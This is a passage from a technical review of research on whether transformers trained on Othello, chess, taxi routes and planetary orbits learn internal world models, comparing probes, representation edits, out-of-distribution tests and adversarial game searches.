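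Both risks depend on the strength of the edit. Davis and colleagues found that weak edits had little or no effect and that edits about ten times stronger than their chosen setting produced nonsense. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) reports that the strength should shrink exponentially as the game record gets longer to keep the output valid. A strength that works after ten moves may therefore be too high after forty. Random vectors of equal length are a good control for general disruption, but they can't rule out that the edit changes the output through a specific pathway that random vectors don't activate.

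In standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues found almost no difference between edits aimed at reachable boards and edits aimed at unreachable ones, whichever method they used. But with adjacent placement and flips, overwriting scored +0.78 for reachable boards and +0.61 for unreachable ones. So the familiarity of the target board matters in some networks, and success on familiar boards can overstate how well later layers handle unfamiliar ones.

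Most of these tests also stop after one prediction. At the next move, the network still works from a game record that implies the old board. Brodjian and colleagues could make an edit last over several steps by also rewriting the network's internal history. A world model in the stricter sense has to keep updating the edited board correctly from then on, and a single successful edit doesn't show that the network would do this.

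A more editable board did not go with better predictions either in the four networks that Brodjian and colleagues trained on Othello and its variants. The network for standard Othello was the easiest to edit and the furthest from optimal prediction on ordinary games, with an excess loss of 0.018. The network for standard placement without flips was the hardest to edit and the closest to optimal, at 0.001. The other two fell in between, in the same order on both measures. A network can therefore predict almost perfectly without an editable board, at least on games like those in its training data. The results don't show that an editable board makes a network worse, because simpler games are easier to predict.

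## Behaviour on openings, positions and rules absent from training

Editing a network's internal representation supplies it with a board, so researchers have to change its input instead to test whether it can work out the board from unfamiliar moves or apply the rules in unfamiliar positions.

### An Othello opening removed from training

Black has four possible first moves in Othello, including C5. (The board here is a mirror image of the one in the earlier examples.) Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on all four openings. Even if only a quarter of the test games began with C5, as in the usual mixture, the error rate on those games would be about 0.05%. The network can't have memorised these sequences, because its training data had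 no games with this opening.

This shift is mild, however. C5 is new only as a first move, since players place a disc there later in almost all random games with other openings. The moves that follow are random and legal, as in training. The starting position is also symmetrical, so every game that begins with C5 is a rotated or mirrored copy of a game with another opening, and its positions are no more unusual. Li and colleagues add that other openings can lead to some of the same boards through a different order of moves. The next section covers forced detours in Othello and on taxi routes, which are a harder test of the same ability.

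Li and colleagues report no probe scores for this network, so we don't know how accurately a probe could have decoded the board after C5.

### Chess games that begin with random moves

Karvonen tested a larger shift by starting chess games with 20 random moves. His Chess-GPT networks then played on against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, which has an Elo rating of roughly 1300. Each score in the table comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

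| Network | Normal start | Normal start, skill vector added | Random start | Random start, skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 72.3% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Random moves can leave one side with a large advantage, but that should pull scores towards 50%, and the networks' scores fell far below that. The networks might have lost track of the board, or, as Karvonen suggests, they might have been imitating weak players. Chess-GPT was trained to predict players' next moves rather than to win. Twenty random moves look like very weak play, so a good predictor should predict more weak moves.

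Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill, which fits this explanation. This is limited evidence by itself, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and could output only two classes, neither of which describes random play.

The skill vector is better evidence. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the difference to the activations during play restored about half of the lost score in both networks. The vector is the same in every position, so it contains no information about where the pieces are, and the networks must have computed the board information needed to win those extra games from the moves. In the larger network, Karvonen added the vector from layer 11 onwards, close to the layer where the board is easiest to decode, so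 it probably did little to improve the network's tracking of the board.

The other half of the loss remains unexplained. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the networks struggle to generalise to such games or whether a better edit would recover more of their ability.

Legality could help settle the question. Imitating weak players can make a network play badly, but it shouldn't make it play illegal moves, because the recorded games of weak players contain only legal ones. Karvonen reports that more than 98% of moves stayed legal when he used the skill vector, but he gives no separate figure for random openings. The illegal-move rate could therefore have been nearly 2%, about ten times the larger network's usual 0.2%. He also didn't probe the network for the board state in these games. Adversarial searches on other chess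 models, some of which use random warm-up moves, test legality more directly.

### Networks that receive the board

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests much stranger positions. Its network has 270 million parameters and was trained on about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's choice of move. The input is a FEN string, a standard line of text that lists the contents of every row of the board, the player to move and a few other details such as castling rights, so the network never has to track the board through a game. The experiments test whether it can apply the rules and choose good moves when given the board.

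Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed all positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen in real games when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They tested the network on such positions and on several artificial ones. The table's second column gives the share of the network's moves that were legal, and the third gives how often the network chose the same move as Stockfish.

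| Positions | Legal | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two to four rooks and three to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

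All four illegal moves on the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece, which cannot legally move because it shields its own king from attack. The network correctly handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece, so it must have learned something about pins that carries over to new sets of pieces.

Agreement with Stockfish is a rough measure of move quality, and it is rougher for starting positions than for puzzles. A puzzle usually has only one good move, but a starting position has several, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good. On Chess960 starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time.

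Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The network's legality score on its starting positions is less impressive than it looks, because the pawns stand in their usual places and a network that always opened by moving the queen's pawn would score 100%. Mészáros and colleagues report that the network's first moves in the 959 positions included 851 ordinary pawn moves and 74 knight moves. The remaining 34 match the number of illegal moves, so the network apparently broke the rules in 34 of the 108 cases where it did not make an ordinary pawn move. It may have been repeating familiar knight moves from squares where the knights no longer stood.

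Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of standard chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network played against five weakened levels of Stockfish, or of a related program for Horde, and against people and other programs on Lichess, an online chess server.

| Game | Legal moves | Score against engines | Place among six | Lichess rating |
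|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th | 1178 |

The share of legal moves barely fell in Chess960, but playing strength against the engines fell a great deal. The drops differ because a network can apply the rules for every piece and still depend on familiar patterns to choose between legal moves. Shuffling the starting pieces weakens Stockfish less because it searches for a good move in any position. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the pieces may have reached more familiar squares before the network took over.

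If errors were independent, the network would make 40 moves of its own without an illegal one in 97% of standard games, 77% of Chess960 games and 19% of Horde games.

Horde changes Black's goal as well as the pieces, and the network's input doesn't include the new goal. The network still won 45 of 250 games as Black, compared with 31 of 250 as White. Capturing pieces, which Black must do to win at Horde, is usually good in standard chess too, so the network may have won as Black without inferring the new goal.

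On Lichess, the network's ratings for standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also play worse in Chess960 because they too depend on memorised openings. The ratings are a less controlled comparison than the engine tournament, because the network faced very different opponents in the two variants. Its opponents were human in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard ones, and their average rating was 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess.

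The 2026 version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited. The results fit that description, though there is some doubt about pieces on unfamiliar starting squares. Mészáros and colleagues didn't probe the network's activations, so we can't tell whether it represented the board correctly when it made an illegal move.

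### Illegal moves in the input

Cao and colleagues gave the Othello-GPT network trained on random games a game that breaks the rules. They first measured how often the network made illegal moves by itself. They sampled 1,000 games from its predictions, and 11.5% contained an illegal move, a rate of about 0.2% per move.

Their main text describes the 7.1% at move 58, mentioned earlier, as the probability of an illegal next move. Their appendix shows that it is cumulative. If $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to illegal moves at move $i$, the curve shows

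$$1 - \prod_{i \le t} (1 - p_i)$$

averaged over the games that are still legal at move $t$. A cumulative probability tends to rise as a game goes on, even if the network is equally reliable throughout. The curve is therefore not evidence that the network makes more errors late in the game.

Cao and colleagues created illegal inputs by replacing a single move, between moves 10 and 34, and leaving the rest of the game record unchanged. Each replacement broke one of their three conditions for a legal move: the new disc went on an occupied square, flanked nothing, or went where only the other player could have moved.

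They then tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the activations. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of legal and illegal moves separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In practice, a warning system may have no labelled examples of the failures it should detect. Cao and colleagues therefore tried a score that needs only legal games. It starts from the distance between the residual stream vectors at successive moves:

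$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|$$

They compared each distance with the average for legal games at the same move number, then compared the four distances from the suspect move onwards with the four before it. They treated unusually short distances as a sign of an illegal move. The AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Measuring the distances between sparse autoencoder features instead raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75.

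An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a useful alarm. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, the score flagged 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 were illegal, as in the network's own games, the score would raise about 240 false alarms for every illegal move it caught.

A probe decoded the board from the same network with over 99% accuracy on ordinary games. We can't assume the same accuracy on the altered games, because the rules don't define the board after an illegal move. Cao and colleagues also had the network continue the altered games, but they compared its activations rather than counting its illegal moves. About eight moves later, its activations were as far from those in the original game as they would have been after a different legal move. An illegal move thus changes the activations in a way that probes can detect, but the study doesn't show whether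 it makes the network's later moves more likely to be illegal.

### Size of the shift

The results so far come from different networks and can't be placed on one scale. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested the same models on shifts of different sizes. They gave general language models a board as a FEN string and asked for the strongest move. The 500 most familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. Another 500 came from playing 20 random moves. For the last 500, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The table gives the share of illegal moves at the models' lowest reasoning settings in March 2026.

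| Model | Well-known positions | After 20 random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The middle column helps with the question about Chess-GPT. Twenty random moves made these models break the rules more often, even though they received the board position and didn't have to track it. Imitation of weak players can't easily explain that. However, Chess-GPT is a different kind of model and had trained on 16 million games.

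Claude's figures partly reflect how it wrote its answers. Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer as illegal if it didn't contain a properly written move, which was true of 14.4% of Claude's answers across all positions, or nearly half of its illegal total. The same was true of only 0.47% of Gemini's answers, so almost all of its errors were real violations of the rules.

Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their best evidence of poor generalisation, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules are harder to follow in some positions than in others. Random placement can put the player whose turn it is in check, where most moves are illegal, and the three sets of positions also differ in their number of pieces. Playing strength is even harder to compare. On randomly placed pieces, the GPT models without extended reasoning chose moves no better than random legal ones,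 even counting only their legal moves.

GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more. With minimal reasoning, it made illegal moves in at least 70% of the positions with randomly placed pieces. With moderate reasoning, its average loss on these positions was 299 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), counting each illegal move as a loss of 1,000, so at most 30% of its moves were illegal. A model's error rate on unfamiliar positions therefore depends on how much computation it uses as well as on what it learned in training.

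In both this study and that of Mészáros and colleagues, the share of legal moves was lowest in the most artificial positions, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. The specialised network made legal moves 90.2% of the time on boards crowded with knights and rooks, while Gemini did so 48.4% of the time with randomly placed pieces. The positions weren't the same, but the gap suggests that a transformer with enough chess training can apply most of the rules in positions very unlike familiar ones.

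Pleiss and colleagues didn't probe the models, so we can't tell whether Gemini and Claude misread the FEN string or represented the right board and misapplied the rules. They also note that they tested only one board notation.

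## Whether a model treats different routes to the same state alike

Driving one block north and then one block east through a street grid leads to the same corner as driving east and then north. A model that tracks location should therefore predict the same possible turns after either route. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test based on this idea that uses only a model's predictions. Because the test needs no probe, its results can be compared with probe scores for the same model.

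### States and the continuations they allow

The test applies to worlds that are deterministic finite automata, meaning they have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Othello, a state is a board plus the player to move, and each legal move leads to exactly one new state. A model recovers such a world if, after any valid sequence, it can produce every valid continuation and no others.

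Vafa and colleagues prove that a model does this if and only if it always gets the set of valid next tokens exactly right. But a model that is nearly perfect on next tokens may be nowhere near recovering the world. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A move is valid if its column still has room. Suppose a model ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7. It can only go wrong when a column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its count can take 1,001 values, so the share of states with no full column is

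$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

The model's predictions are valid in more than 99% of states, although it contains no information about the board.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a better test. Two states are different only if some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, and that continuation may have to be long. Suppose column 1 has three free places on one board and five on another, and the other columns are half empty. Any one move is valid on both boards. The difference appears only when the players drop four discs in column 1, which fit on the second board but not the first. Vafa and colleagues call the set of such continuations the boundary between two states, leaving out any continuation that already separates the states before its last move.

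### Compression and distinction

Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are valid from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set a model accepts after sequence $s$. The true boundary $B^W$ contains the shortest continuations that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The model's boundary $B^m$ contains the shortest continuations it accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$.

The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. It has two scores:

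$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences between the states that appear in the model's predictions. Precision is the share of differences in the model's predictions that are real.

The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. There are no real differences to find, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. A model has to do well on both this test and the distinction test. The Connect-4 guesser accepts everything after every sequence, so it would get a perfect compression score but zero distinction recall.

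A transformer gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the researcher must decide what counts as accepting a continuation. Vafa and colleagues required each token to have a probability above 0.01. They couldn't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sampled 30 complete continuations of the first sequence. A pair fails if any token in them falls below the threshold after the second sequence. This test is very strict. With 60-token continuations, each pair involves 1,800 checks, so if tokens failed independently at a rate of one in 2,600, half of all pairs would fail.

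### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. They used the start and end points of real trips from early 2014 and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and fewer than 100 compass directions, such as "N" or "SW", followed by an end token. The models never receive the map. The state they need to track consists of the current intersection and the destination.

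The three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million paths that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks. On new pairs of origins and destinations, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each model's last layer to predict the current intersection.

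| Training routes | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike in half the compression pairs. The model would score 100% on compression if the test looked only one token ahead.

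The compression score also depends heavily on the threshold. These are the results for the random-walk model from a smaller set of trials:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The failure rate of one half is partly due to the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.0001, the model does fairly well on all three scores, though Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold gives a perfect result.

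To test whether the scores matter in practice, they added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
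| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

At 75%, the random-walk model's score fell to 51% when the legal turn it ranked lowest replaced a random one.

A single detour usually seems to have been enough to make the shortest-path model fail. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1%, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour, and the model completed 69%. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help. The noisy shortest paths contained 14 times as many tokens as the plain ones, and Vafa and colleagues trained a much larger network on them, but that model was no more robust. The random walks contained less than three times as many tokens as the noisy shortest paths, and they are the only training routes that regularly lead away from the destination.

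Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds a false street only when it can't explain a generated route without one. The random-walk model's map had streets that run in impossible directions and pass over other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

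### The taxi model's internal map

This conclusion does not hold for the random-walk model's internal map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the model's residual stream over many visits to each intersection, then located the taxi on new rides by finding the average closest to the current residual stream. At the best layer, this method identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time.

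They also tested whether the model uses this location. They chose cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, and edited its encoded location to another intersection that was also one move away, but in a different direction. The model then chose the move that was right for the edited location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with edits based on random intersections.

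A model with an accurate map that it uses can apparently still fail half of the compression pairs. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection. The two routes had led to the same decoded location, and the failures came later, during the continuation. To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination:

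| Moves to destination | Compression | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

Across all distances, both routes decoded to the right intersection 99.8% of the time. If low compression meant that the model failed to recognise a shared location, moving the destination should have made little difference. The compression score seems to measure mainly whether the model can complete a long trip correctly, so it is useful as a warning about behaviour but a poor guide to what the model represents.

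When Beckmann and colleagues had the model drive between randomly chosen points, most of its illegal moves (57%) came late in trips that were still far from their destination, at least 60 moves in with at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides meet both conditions. Repeated detours cause trouble in the same way, by keeping the taxi far from its destination for a long time. A single forced turn had no distinct effect on the encoded location. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, the model completed 72% of trips with frequent adversarial detours instead of 63%, and its compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Unreliable tracking therefore explains some of the failures, though many remained.

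Longer training helps too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Their ordinary next-token model scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with 75% random detours. Their NextLat model, which was also trained to produce internal states from which a small network can predict the next internal state, scored 0.71 and completed 95%.

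Their other results cast doubt on compression as a predictor of robustness. A model trained to predict several tokens at once also completed 95% of routes with detours, although its compression score was only 0.64. A model trained with another multi-token method scored 0.32 on compression but completed 87%, slightly more than the ordinary model. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction does raise compression scores for models trained on shortest paths.

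Beckmann and colleagues propose a stricter decoding score, the share of intersections they can identify correctly on at least 90% of visits. The table compares this score with the share of trips each model completed under adversarial detours at a 75% rate.

| Training | Intersections decoded reliably | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 0.2% |
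| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model with NextLat | 99.9% | 78.5% |

The strict score separates the robust models from the brittle ones far more clearly than the original probe, which gave the shortest-path model 91%. The gap between that model's two scores may be partly due to the decoders, since Beckmann and colleagues used a simpler one with at most 100 examples per intersection. During one training run, the strict score and success on detours also rose together.

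This is good evidence that decoding can help predict which models will be robust. But the five models fall into only two groups, which differ in their training data. Within the random-walk group, the decoding scores are almost identical, while the share of completed trips ranges from 63% to 79%.

### Othello openings that reach the same board

Othello players can often reach the same board by playing the same moves in a different order. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on both of Li's networks and also replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones.

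| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 1% detours | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% | 1% |

Without detours, both networks played only legal games. This is limited evidence, because a network that starts from the same position and always picks its top move would play the same game every time.

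The championship network's ordinary error rate explains some of its collapse. Its top move is illegal about 5% of the time even on ordinary championship games. At that rate, it would choose 54 moves without an error only about 6% of the time, which matches the result with 10% detours. With 50% detours, the network chooses only about 30 moves per game, so at that rate it should finish about 20% of games legally. It finished 1%, so the unfamiliar positions must have made it considerably less reliable.

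Vafa and colleagues write that existing measures show the two Othello networks performing similarly. But the probes that Li and colleagues trained made more than five times as many errors on the championship network as on the other. In Othello, as with the taxi models, the network whose state was easier to decode was also more robust. A large difference in error rates can look small when expressed as accuracy, though. A probe accuracy of 91%, which sounds high, came with near-total failure under detours in both settings.

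The comparison covers only two Othello networks, and they were trained on different data, so it can't show that the better board representation caused the robustness. Neither study matched probe errors to illegal moves in the games with detours, so we also can't tell from it which positions a network will get wrong.

There is a more basic objection to the scores for networks trained on expert games or shortest paths. Suppose a model predicts shortest paths perfectly. It should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject most valid continuations and get a low distinction recall. Similarly, a good predictor of championship games should rule out terrible moves. It might also have good reason to predict different moves on the same board, since the order of the opening moves can reveal something about the players. *Verification of the Implicit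 World Model in a Generative Model* argues that a model trained on samples can be expected at best to produce only valid sequences, not all of them. (It also compares detours with a stronger adversary for chess models, which the next section covers.)

This objection doesn't apply to the detour results. Whatever its training data, a model that tracks its location should be able to make a legal turn after being forced off its route. The detour results are therefore better evidence of brittleness than the compression and distinction scores.

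Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on general language models from 2024, using puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the compression test only 21% of the time, because it often judged the same further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A model can also treat two routes to the same state alike or differently when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an inductive-bias probe. A foundation model is trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to new tasks, and its inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn from limited examples. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one doesn't read activations.

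For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a trained network on 100 labelled move sequences, which means that they continued its training on this new task, and then had it label other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board that $x$ leads to, the two scores are

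$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether sequences that lead to the same board get the same label, and D-IB measures whether sequences that lead to different boards get different ones. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. They used 210 openings that reach the same board after ten moves in different orders, which stops a network from identifying a board just by which squares the players have used.

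The transformer chose a legal top move 99.9% of the time in ordinary games, but it scored only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer that started from random weights and was fine-tuned on the same labels scored 0.71 for R-IB and 0.84 for D-IB.

Vafa and colleagues then looked at which boards the networks confused. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. The four other types of network they tested showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned networks to output the full board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

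This fits what training rewards, but the rest of the board may still be encoded. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model. For 91% of intersections, the encoded location was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to that of any other group. Individual intersections could still be decoded almost without error. They argue that this grouping makes the model more robust, because if it confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next move will still be legal.

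### Orbits without gravity

The 2025 study's best-known result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of future positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Newton's laws derive those orbits from a state that consists of masses, relative positions and velocities. The force between a planet and its sun follows from the same state:

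$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a simple method the true state and the same examples, and the program recovered Newton's law from its answers every time. A transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

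### Fine-tuning as a test

Vafa and colleagues defend fine-tuning by arguing that people use foundation models for new tasks, so a state that doesn't help with new tasks has limited value. The check with the true state also shows that the examples contained enough information to find the law. But the method in that check received only the state, while the transformer's activations contain much other information that could fit a small dataset equally well.

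Predicting random labels for Othello boards is an especially odd task. If a network represents each square separately and accurately, two boards that differ by one disc will have similar activations, and after a few examples the network will tend to give them the same label. That would lower its D-IB even though its representation is perfect. Similar activations wouldn't explain why sequences that lead to the same board get different labels, so the R-IB result is harder to dismiss.

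The scores also depend on the size of the new dataset. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The number of training steps had much less effect.

The most serious problem is that the scores don't predict success on more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to answer questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The pretrained transformer answered this question correctly 95.6% of the time and the randomly initialised one 75.4%, although the randomly initialised one had better inductive-bias scores. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transfer better, citing correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). They omit the signs of these correlations, and recalculating them from the published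 scores gives the same sizes but shows that all three are negative, largely because of one untrained network with an extreme ratio. Among the five pretrained networks alone, they are still negative, at about −0.6 to −0.7. Pretraining on Othello moves clearly helps a network answer questions about the board, and the inductive-bias scores don't capture this benefit.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which bins are neighbours. In the released model, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its token vector with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances.

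Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the problem. When a transformer's context held only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. When the context held 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The transformer with the longer context had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, and its predictions were more accurate than those of the transformer that encoded the force.

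Each network contains a decodable state that suits its training task, so a test for Newton's force alone would miss the state that the more accurate network uses. But fitting an ellipse works only while planets follow ellipses. If a third large body disturbed the orbit, a network would need something closer to the force to predict the planet's motion. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would generalise better to such unfamiliar cases.

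## Searching for legal games that make a chess model fail

Random detours and unusual openings cover only a few of the possible games, and may miss those on which a model performs worst. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, wrote programs that search for such games in chess. They also trained a board probe for every model they attacked, which lets readers compare probe accuracy with robustness in the same models.

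### Soundness

A model is sound if it never continues a valid game in an invalid way. If $W(s)$ is the set of valid continuations after the moves $s$, and $m(s)$ is the model's choice, soundness means that

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid } s \text{ that has a valid continuation}$$

Testing can disprove soundness with a single counterexample but can't prove it, however many games the model completes without error. Soundness doesn't require a model to consider every legal move, so a model that imitates strong players isn't penalised for ignoring terrible ones. This avoids one objection to the compression and distinction scores.

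The models can also output a token that marks the end of the game. If a model outputs it while play could continue, Balogh and Jelasity count that as a failure too.

### Models and opponents

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games played by the engine Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

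The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, the distribution objective, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all squares from which the player can move a piece, and then over all legal destinations for that piece. This teaches the rules without any strategy. The other two objectives add a joint probe to each of these. This is a linear board probe trained together with the model, so training also favours models whose board state the probe can read. For models trained without a joint probe, Balogh and Jelasity trained a linear probe afterwards and left the model unchanged.

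In the tests, the model plays Black and always makes its top choice. Each game begins with ten moves from a training game, and then one of five opponents takes over as White:

- The illegal-move seeker looks one move ahead. It picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to any single invalid reply.
- The probe attacker picks the legal move after which the board probe has the largest error.
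- The detour player picks the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as in the adversarial detours on taxi routes.
- The random player picks any legal move.
- The cooperative player picks the legal move that the model ranks highest.

All five play only legal moves, so any failure is the model's own.

### Small error rates and long games

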